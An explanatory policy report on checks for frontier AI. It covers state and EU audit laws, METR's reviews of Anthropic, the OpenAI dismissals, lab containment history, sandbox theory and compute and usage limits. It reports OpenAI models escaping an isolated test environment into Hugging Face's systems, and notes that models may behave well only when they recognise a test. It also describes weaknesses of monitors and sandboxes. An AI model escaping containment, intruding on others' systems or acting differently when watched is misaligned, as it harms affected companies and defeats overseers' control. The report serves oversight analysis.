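| EU AI Act | Outside evaluators, for companies that sign a voluntary code | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and it penalises false statements about catastrophic risk. That makes lying about records riskier, but nobody outside the company routinely checks the records. New York's law is similar. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which requires audits, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two laws. In Illinois, the audits and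 the duty to publish a safety framework both start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

An Illinois audit mainly examines procedures. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it works as intended. Companies will have to publish redacted audit reports, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. OpenAI proposed a similar audit for federal law. Its main weakness, Khan pointed out, is that the developer writes the framework, so the auditor checks the company against its own promises and does not judge whether its public reports are complete or its redactions are justified.

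The technology industry group TechNet made nearly the opposite complaint. Its representative told Illinois lawmakers that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Daily Herald reported. Later amendments, which addressed concerns from Anthropic, a state agency and others, clarified what auditors must examine and what qualifications they need. Lawmakers also delayed the start by a year. Khan's and TechNet's criticisms are both fair, because checking only facts that anyone could verify establishes little about safety, and auditors have no accepted standard for judging safety itself.

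The EU's rules come closer to testing the product. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to let independent evaluators test these models. They can skip this step if a model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw the model.

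Congress could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one happens. OpenAI's plan would replace the state laws with a federal one, and Khan warns that if Congress overrides the state laws before federal testing methods exist, neither set of rules will work until they do. Even the state laws' sponsors do not think the laws are enough. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked the leading companies to agree immediately on a way to slow development that outsiders could verify. The sponsors thought coordinated slowing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

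### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn without legal powers. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". In October METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as a best guess. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

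They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An assurance that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited holds only until a more capable model arrives. It also depends on measuring those capabilities, which is getting harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. The judgement that the model was safe therefore depended partly on the accuracy of Anthropic's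 records.

METR had criticised an earlier report for similar reasons. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. Other evidence, including METR's own tests, had persuaded it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. This kind of review is good at finding errors in records and gaps in arguments, but less able to supply the missing proof of safety.

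For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but did not, and it made no redactions. METR's access has since grown. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic also gave up any veto over METR's risk analysis.

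METR soon used the extra access to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Greater access also gave Anthropic more to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions were important. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research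 could make the danger worse. But readers cannot check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgement.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October 2026, raised doubts about whether employees can do so safely. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact in its investigation of the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The other two were Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

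*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had investigated and found that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons and did not connect the firings to METR.

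The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored, and said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

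Outsiders cannot tell who is right while OpenAI keeps its evidence private, and both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during the breach investigation, so an employee might have broken a rule while honestly trying to help the auditor. They fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving evaluators less access, even though Sam Altman promised in September to give them access like an employee's. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

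Whatever the reason for the firings, other employees may now tell evaluators less. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would protect both staff and confidential information. The law offers limited help, since California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to public authorities, or to colleagues with the power to act, but does not mention private evaluators.

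### What makes an audit worth more

Access determines which claims an auditor can test. With only a report to read, METR could judge Anthropic's argument but could not check whether the underlying records were complete. An auditor needs the raw logs, the most capable internal models, private conversations with staff, and the freedom to choose what to examine. Otherwise the company can prepare whatever it expects the auditor to ask for.

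A favourable verdict is more believable when the auditor is independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says that if the staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal independence standards for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it is not simply a friendly reviewer, but they do not rule out a subtler bias. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 without pay, which removes one conflict of interest but would be hard to sustain for dozens of audits a year. Anthropic has suggested pooled funding and a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs with developers.

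An auditor who can publish can warn people outside the company. In its June framework, Anthropic proposed that public readers of a risk report should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with all the company's information. METR's November assessment was so heavily redacted that it fell well short of that standard, though Anthropic had proposed it for its own reports, not METR's. Claude, which Anthropic asked to review the August report, also criticised the complete removal of one of the most informative incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Khan proposes giving a regulator the full version in confidence and having someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions. This would protect trade secrets without letting the company alone decide what counts as one.

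An auditor that cannot stop a release depends on others to act on its findings. METR cannot stop one, and Gyges notes that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Fines are a weak substitute for the power to stop a release. California's law caps the fine for a violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law counts developers as large only if they make more than $500 million a year. A company might reasonably decide to pay the fine rather than delay an important model. The power to stop a release is also of little use to a regulator that does not know what is wrong. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but key officials did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

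## What isolation and sandboxes can guarantee

Isolation lets people study something dangerous before it reaches the outside world, where inspectors and auditors would have to look for its effects. Software developers run untested programs on locked-down computers, financial regulators let firms try new products on a limited number of customers, and biologists work with germs in sealed laboratories, which have the longest record of failures of the three.

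### High-containment laboratories

A high-containment laboratory has two sets of barriers. The inner set keeps germs away from the staff, usually with a cabinet that draws air in and filters it, along with gloves, gowns and masks. The outer set keeps germs inside the building. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) must be separate from others and have double-door airlocks, filters on the outgoing air, and lower pressure inside so that air leaks inwards. BSL-4, the highest level, is for germs such as Ebola virus. Staff there use sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply. The biosafety levels closely resemble the four that NIH set for genetic engineering in 1976.

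In July 2003 the World Health Organization announced that SARS, a deadly new lung disease, had stopped spreading. Within ten months the virus had infected laboratory workers in three Asian cities.

The first was a doctoral student in Singapore. Investigators found that SARS virus had contaminated laboratory samples of West Nile virus, and they also blamed inappropriate procedures (Singapore Ministry of Health, *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety*, 2003). The student did not infect anyone else.

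Airlocks and filters cannot stop a germ from leaving a laboratory inside a person who feels well. In December 2003 a researcher in Taipei caught SARS after working on the virus in a BSL-4 laboratory, according to *New Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) Case In Taiwan* (Singapore Ministry of Health, 2003). The researcher was probably exposed on 5 December. Two days later the researcher flew to Singapore, and began to feel unwell only on 10 December, after returning home, according to *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS* (UN News).

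The Beijing outbreak in 2004 was worse. Staff at the National Institute of Virology treated SARS virus in a BSL-3 laboratory to kill it, then used it in a general laboratory without testing whether the treatment had worked. WHO considered this the most likely cause but could not rule out others, according to Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004). At least four staff may have caught the virus at the institute. Two of them fell ill in early February, but doctors did not identify SARS at the time.

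A third, a 26-year-old woman, fell ill in late March and infected a nurse, who passed the virus to relatives and others. CIDRAP News' *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004) reported nine cases, including the woman's mother, who died. Officials quarantined hundreds of people.

If WHO's explanation is right, people in Beijing carried the virus out because they believed it was dead, and the walls and filters may have worked perfectly. Garbuglia and colleagues note that staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made a similar mistake with anthrax ten years later. In the same year, staff at one of the agency's laboratories sent out a mild flu strain without realising that it also contained the far more dangerous H5N1 bird flu.

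Equipment fails too. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged waste pipe at a British high-containment site and infected livestock. In 2019 expired disinfectant in Lanzhou, China, let Brucella bacteria escape into the air, and the city had recorded 10,528 human cases by the end of November 2020.

### How often containment fails

American laboratories must report every "release" of the most dangerous germs and toxins to the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects the laboratories allowed to keep them. A release includes anything that exposes a worker, such as a needle injury or an animal bite, even if nothing escapes from the building.

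The table combines figures from the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, a US agriculture department report on 2020 (USDA, 2022), and, for earlier figures, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*.

| Period | Reported releases | Infections or illnesses among workers | Deaths or spread to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 639 | 11 | None |
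| 2020 | 158 | 1 | None |
| 2024 | 273 | None | None |

The program reports no illness in the general public from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. That is a good record, but it is too short to rule out rare outbreaks. If outbreaks happened at random at a constant rate, 22 years without one would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate above about one every seven years. For a virus that could start a pandemic, even one outbreak in 50 years might be too many. Many of the listed agents, such as botulinum toxin, cannot spread from person to person, so the record provides even less evidence about those that can.

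Most of the people exposed in 2024 did not work in registered laboratories. Of the 945 people whose employers provided medical checks or treatment, 876 were at unregistered organisations. These are typically hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where staff may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it contained something they should have handled behind a barrier.

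Published research shows worse outcomes than the American figures, partly because scientists and journalists write about serious accidents, while the American program also records trivial ones. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,126 incidents worldwide and found that 13 per cent had led to outbreaks of at least five cases and 7 per cent to a death. The study also found that higher containment was associated with better outcomes, and that failure to kill germs properly, as in Beijing, made both deaths and outbreaks more likely.

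Human error causes more laboratory infections than equipment failure does. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) attributed 69 per cent of 309 infections to procedural errors. Only three involved germs in the highest risk group, but far fewer people work with those, so the small number does not show that the work is safer.

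Nobody can calculate a worldwide failure rate, because most accidents outside a few countries go unreported and the number of laboratories is uncertain. Garbuglia and colleagues cite counts of BSL-4 laboratories ranging from 43 to 110. Even in the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* finds no general federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties, except the one covering listed germs and toxins. Federal policy still generally excludes privately funded research, as the NIH guidelines did in 1976.

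### Drexler's sealed laboratories

The American engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), planned much tighter containment for molecular manufacturing, a technology he expected engineers to develop. Tiny machines called assemblers would build products molecule by molecule. Some assemblers would be able to copy themselves, so one that got loose might multiply out of control.

Drexler proposed letting people experiment only inside sealed laboratories about the size of a thumb. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains why such a small laboratory could be secure. An assembler might be a thousandth of a millimetre across, so a wall one centimetre thick would be 10,000 times the assembler's width, equivalent to a wall more than ten kilometres thick around a person. A spark of static electricity could incinerate everything inside. Researchers could therefore build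 whatever they liked without a committee's permission, and only information would come out.

This was early control without the monopoly that the Acheson–Lilienthal board had wanted for atomic energy. It would have protected the freedom to experiment, which critics of early control value, while preventing anyone from possessing the dangerous machines. But the information released from the sealed laboratories could have included the design of a dangerous machine, which anyone with an unsealed assembler could then have built. The plan would have worked only while every assembler was in a sealed laboratory, so somebody would still have had to stop governments and companies from making their own.

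Nobody has built such an assembler, so the plan is untested. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits Drexler's book with the first discussion of safeguards for these machines, which others later developed into proposals for regulation. Drexler came to believe that public misreading of the book had made molecular manufacturing taboo in the United States for a decade. Warning about a technology long before it exists can also discourage useful research.

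### What the 2021 theorem proves

A software sandbox restricts what a program can reach, such as files, other programs and the internet. The strictest version is a computer with no connection to any other. Developers often use weaker sandboxes because an AI agent without access to tools can't do much work for them to test.

The well-known paper *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) appears to show that no sandbox could hold a sufficiently advanced AI. Its proof concerns whether there could be a perfect harm-checker, a procedure that always correctly determines whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.

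The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. They imagine a program that runs another program, *T*, on an input, *I*, and then runs a routine that harms people, which starts only if *T* stops. A perfect harm-checker would classify this program as harmful exactly when *T* stops on *I*. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible, so no perfect harm-checker can exist.

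The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that works for every possible program. People can often settle the question for a particular program. For example, they can prove that a program that adds two numbers, prints the answer and stops is harmless.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *n* bits of memory that receives no new input can be in at most 2^*n* different states, so if it has not stopped after 2^*n* steps, it is repeating itself and will never stop. Turing's question is therefore answerable in principle for a real computer, but running that many steps is infeasible, because even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Large AI models are hard to predict because of their size and complexity, which would be a problem even if Turing had been wrong.

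A cautious checker avoids the contradiction. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if the controls block it when it would do harm and let it act otherwise. If the checker may also answer "don't know", and operators block everything it cannot prove harmless, they will block many harmless programs but let no harmful ones through, as long as the checker's proofs are correct. Engineers already use such proofs for limited tasks like train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence restricted to such tasks could not help with epidemics or poverty. They may be right, but the theorem does not establish this claim about usefulness.

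Isolation does not depend on predicting what the program will do. The proof itself assumes that running *T* cannot hurt anyone, because *T* is cut off from the outside world. Engineers can concentrate on the sandbox, which is much smaller and simpler than an AI model. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, did exactly what its specification required. Later proofs showed that it could keep programs from reading each other's data.

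Even those proofs cover only the ways out of a sandbox that its designers included in their model. They assume, for example, that the processor behaves as its makers describe. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws that let a program learn secrets from parts of a computer's memory that were supposed to be off limits. The flaws affected most modern computers.

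The theorem rules out a single automatic test that regulators could use to correctly approve or reject any AI system, but it does not establish whether a particular company's sandbox will contain the system inside it.

### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered outside companies' systems. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

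That delay matters as much as the escape, because only the people running a sandbox know what is inside. If they don't notice that it has got out, nobody else knows what to look for. Once the Taipei researcher fell ill, his contacts had a name for the disease and health officials could trace them. Hugging Face, by contrast, had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it could have known that the intruder came from a test. A developer would have a better chance of catching an escape early if it monitored every connection from outside the sandbox and could cut it off. It should also be ready to warn the affected companies immediately.

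### Regulatory sandboxes

The harm to contain is different in a regulatory sandbox, where real customers may already be using the product. The regulator tries to limit how many people the product can hurt and how badly, using legal barriers such as a cap on the number of customers, a time limit, a duty to pay compensation, and the power to end the test.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first prominent regulatory sandbox in 2016, and more than 50 countries have since copied it. A firm had to show that its product was new, might benefit consumers and was ready to test. The FCA could then give the firm a restricted licence, advise it on how the rules applied, or waive some of its own rules. Tests usually lasted up to six months. By late 2017 the FCA had received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50.

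The safeguards varied with the product. When firms tested automated financial advice, qualified human advisers checked what the software recommended and could correct it. Firms that transferred money using digital currencies had to guarantee the full amount and refund any customer whose money went missing. Every firm also needed a plan for closing the test without harming its customers. These protections are sensible, but they make the test less realistic. Advice checked by a human, for instance, may be much safer than the advice customers will get once the checks stop.

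Most of the evidence about the scheme concerns business success. The FCA reported in its 2017 review that about 90 per cent of the firms that finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and that at least 40 per cent had attracted investment. The best-known independent study, a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, made use of the firms' entry in successive rounds. It found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering, and that their chance of raising any rose by half. A later version also found that they were more likely to survive and to file patents.

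Those results matter to a government that wants more start-ups, but they are poor evidence of safety. People may invest in a firm because the regulator has looked at it, whether or not its product is good for customers, and a firm can survive for years by selling something harmful. A study of safety would compare complaints, compensation payments and enforcement cases at firms that had been through the sandbox with those at similar firms that had not. It would also have to follow customers for a long time, because bad pension advice may not hurt them until they retire, decades after a six-month test.

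The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with others. The original deadline was August 2026, but an amending law came into force days before it, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Member states now have until 2 August 2027, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The European Commission's AI Office may also set up a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies.

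In the EU's sandboxes, a company agrees on a plan with the authorities, who can stop the test if they find a serious risk that nobody can reduce. A company that follows the plan in good faith will not face fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. At the end, the company receives a report that it can use as evidence when it applies for approval.

The timetable leaves little room to learn from the sandboxes. The Act's rules for stand-alone "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from EU governments. That is four months after the new sandbox deadline, so a country that opens its sandbox at the last moment could barely finish one short test before companies have to comply. Some American states have moved sooner, and Utah already has a supervised pilot for AI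 in medicine.

### Deciding what may leave

Isolation is worth the trouble only if something useful eventually comes out, such as a vaccine, an answer or a product for sale. But isolation doesn't show whether that thing is safe. After the Beijing outbreak, WHO told laboratories to rigorously test their methods for killing viruses before relying on them. They can do this by trying to grow any surviving virus from a treated sample.

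How hard it is to check an isolated AI model's output depends on what the model is allowed to send out. If researchers let out only mathematical proofs, a simple program can check each step, and nobody has to trust the model. Checking thousands of lines of computer code for a hidden flaw is much harder. Alfonseca and colleagues, summarising the philosopher Nick Bostrom, warn that any communication with an isolated superintelligence could be risky, because it could escape through the people who read its messages. It is harder still to judge whether the model itself is safe to release, since it will meet people and situations that the sandbox did not contain, and it may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

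Isolating its best model from the public does little to reduce a company's leverage, because the company can still use the model inside a secure data centre to write code, find new drugs or design the next model.

The decision to end isolation therefore needs its own rules, preferably written before the test begins. In the FCA's scheme, a firm with a restricted licence must satisfy the regulator before it can serve the general public. The United States has few such rules for frontier models. No law requires approval before release, but in summer 2026 officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Nolan.

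## What caps, rate limits and staged release can guarantee

Once a technology leaves isolation, governments can still limit how much of it people make or use, limit how fast it improves, and require developers to release it in stages. Limits mainly provide time and staged release mainly provides information, so neither makes a technology safe unless somebody uses the time well or acts on the information. The time gained from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran could be estimated fairly precisely because inspectors could count the centrifuges it restricted.

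### A year's warning from Iran

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Iran raises the share by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU), and the Washington Institute, an American think tank, estimates that enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU. A country's "breakout time" is how long it would need to do that much work.

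American negotiators had instructions to extend Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, to a year for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The deal limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model, for ten years. According to the Washington Institute, American officials estimated that each IR-1 did 0.9 to 1.0 separative work units (SWU) a year, while Iran used 0.66. At 0.9 SWU each, the permitted centrifuges would do 4,554 SWU a year, so the 5,000 SWU needed for one bomb would take about 13 months.

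| IR-1 centrifuges running | Breakout time at 0.66 SWU each | At 0.9 SWU each | At 1.0 SWU each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 (roughly all that Iran had installed before the deal) | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 9,000 (the number running in October 2015) | 10 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 5,060 (the limit) | 18 months | 13 months | 12 months |

These figures assume that Iran starts with natural uranium. Most of the work of enrichment comes early, so a stockpile of partly enriched uranium gives a country a long head start. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) notes that reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort of reaching weapons grade. With enough 20 per cent uranium, the same 5,060 centrifuges would need only roughly six weeks to do the remaining work of about 500 SWU. The deal therefore also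 limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent and the stockpile to 300 kg of uranium gas, both for 15 years. That much gas contains about 7 kg of the roughly 25 kg of uranium-235 needed for a bomb.

The negotiators also had to stop Iran from replacing its centrifuges with better ones. If each of the 5,060 machines had done 5 SWU a year, which is plausible for newer designs, breakout would have taken about ten weeks. The deal therefore allowed Iran to test only a short list of advanced models for ten years, mostly as single machines or in small groups. EEAS's *Annex I*, the text of Iran's nuclear commitments, required Iran to get approval from a commission of the deal's members before building a working prototype of any new type.

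Critics doubted that a year's breakout time meant much. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argued that one bomb's worth of uranium would achieve little, so no government would plan around it. If so, the real warning might have been longer than a year, since Iran would probably have wanted several bombs. Iran would also have had to turn the uranium into a weapon, which former US officials told journalists could take another year. But breakout time measures what a country can do, not what it intends, as the Arms Control Association points out. It also gives useful warning only if inspectors notice when the country begins.

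### What became of the year

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still put its breakout time at about 12 months. Iran then began to exceed the limits one by one. By June 2020 it was running more than 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced centrifuges, and it had a stockpile of 1,088 kg. The Arms Control Association put the breakout time at three to six months.

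In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent and stopped giving inspectors the extra access it had accepted under the deal. A senior Pentagon official told Congress in 2023 that Iran could make one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, by the IAEA's estimate, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

Iran did most of this openly. It told the IAEA about its early breaches in advance, and the Arms Control Association interpreted them as a way to press for sanctions relief. The limits therefore gave other governments the warning the negotiators had wanted, and several years to respond. Diplomacy failed to restore the limits, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

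The bombing did great damage, but because of it inspectors also lost their access and can no longer check the numbers that go into a breakout estimate. Iran has not let them return to any of the sites bombed in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began in February 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections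 resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

Any limit on a technology depends on governments continuing to want it. The Iran nuclear deal's limit on centrifuge numbers lost American support less than three years after it took effect, and it would have expired in January 2026 even if everyone had kept to the deal. Its supporters can fairly say that the limit worked while the United States took part and that politics ended it.

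### Why a limit on training compute loosens

A fixed limit on training compute permits more capable models as researchers find better training methods and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If it halves every *h* months, then after *h* × log₂(100), or about 6.6*h*, months, developers will be able to reach a level of performance within the limit that would now take 100 times as much compute.

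| Computing needed halves every | Improvement per year | Time until a fixed limit is 100 times looser |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 7.8 years |

At the middle rate, a little over four years from now, a developer could obey the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP and still train a model as good as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. This assumes that research continues at its past speed. Scher and colleagues expected the limit to become somewhat less restrictive in this way before their treaty took effect.

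Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This figure measures what users pay to run a model, so it is not a rate for training. Cheaper chips and competition between companies can also lower that price. The estimate still suggests a problem with limiting only training, because many models give better answers if they use more computing on each one, and that computing is becoming cheaper.

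Governments could keep lowering the limit, which would require inspectors to find ever smaller sites, or they could restrict the research. Restricting research is harder for AI than it was for centrifuges under the Iran deal. Inspectors could watch Iran's centrifuge research because engineers had to build and spin real machines, but the deal let Iran continue designing new centrifuges on computers, including at universities. AI researchers do most of their work on computers, so a similar exemption would leave most of it unrestricted.

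A threshold that triggers a review can survive this loosening better than one that triggers a ban. Regulators can set it low without stopping much useful work, as the NIH did with its 10-litre limit on some bacterial cultures, and adjust it as they learn. It delays projects less than a ban would, since most will go ahead after the review.

### Limits on use

AI services already limit how much each customer can use, for example by capping requests per minute or words per day. Providers do this mainly to control costs and share out scarce chips, but the limits also hinder misuse. A thief with one stolen account cannot use it to attack thousands of companies at once, and an account that keeps hitting its limit may alert the provider's security staff.

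These limits work only if the company can tell who is behind each account. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, a task that needs a million requests would take one account almost three years, but 1,000 accounts could finish it in a day. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. By those figures, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped many ordinary customers.

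Companies can make extra accounts harder to get by asking for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document, as banks do. They can also look for groups of accounts that pay with the same card or send similar requests. Stricter checks exclude people without documents and make it harder to use AI anonymously. They also miss people who reach a model through another company's app. The app may send thousands of people's requests through a single business account, so the AI company has to rely on the app's owner to know who they are.

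Even if a company could identify every user perfectly, usage limits would not prevent harm that takes only one or a few answers. Someone planning to make a poison may need far fewer good replies than any limit would allow. People who run a published model on their own computers have no account to limit. The limits also don't apply to the company itself, which can use its own model as much as its chips allow. If the company also decides which customers get higher limits, the limits may add to its leverage.

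### Waiting before AI builds its successor

A rate limit on improvement would apply to a company's use of its own models. Amodei's November plan would have companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in AI research. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much progress is at stake. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months.

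| Wait | Growth in time horizon over the same period |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own commitment) | 1.1 times |
| 60 days | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times |

During a 60-day wait, a company would therefore do its research with a model whose time horizon was about two-thirds as long as it would be without the wait. With a 90-day wait, the time horizon would be a little over half as long. The nine-month figure corresponds to a stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, which would let only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier help with AI research.

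The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent whatever assumptions were used. With a 10 per cent error either way, the growth forgone in 60 to 90 days would be between about 1.4 and 1.9 times. That growth is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 1.5-fold gain in time horizon therefore does not always represent the same gain in ability.

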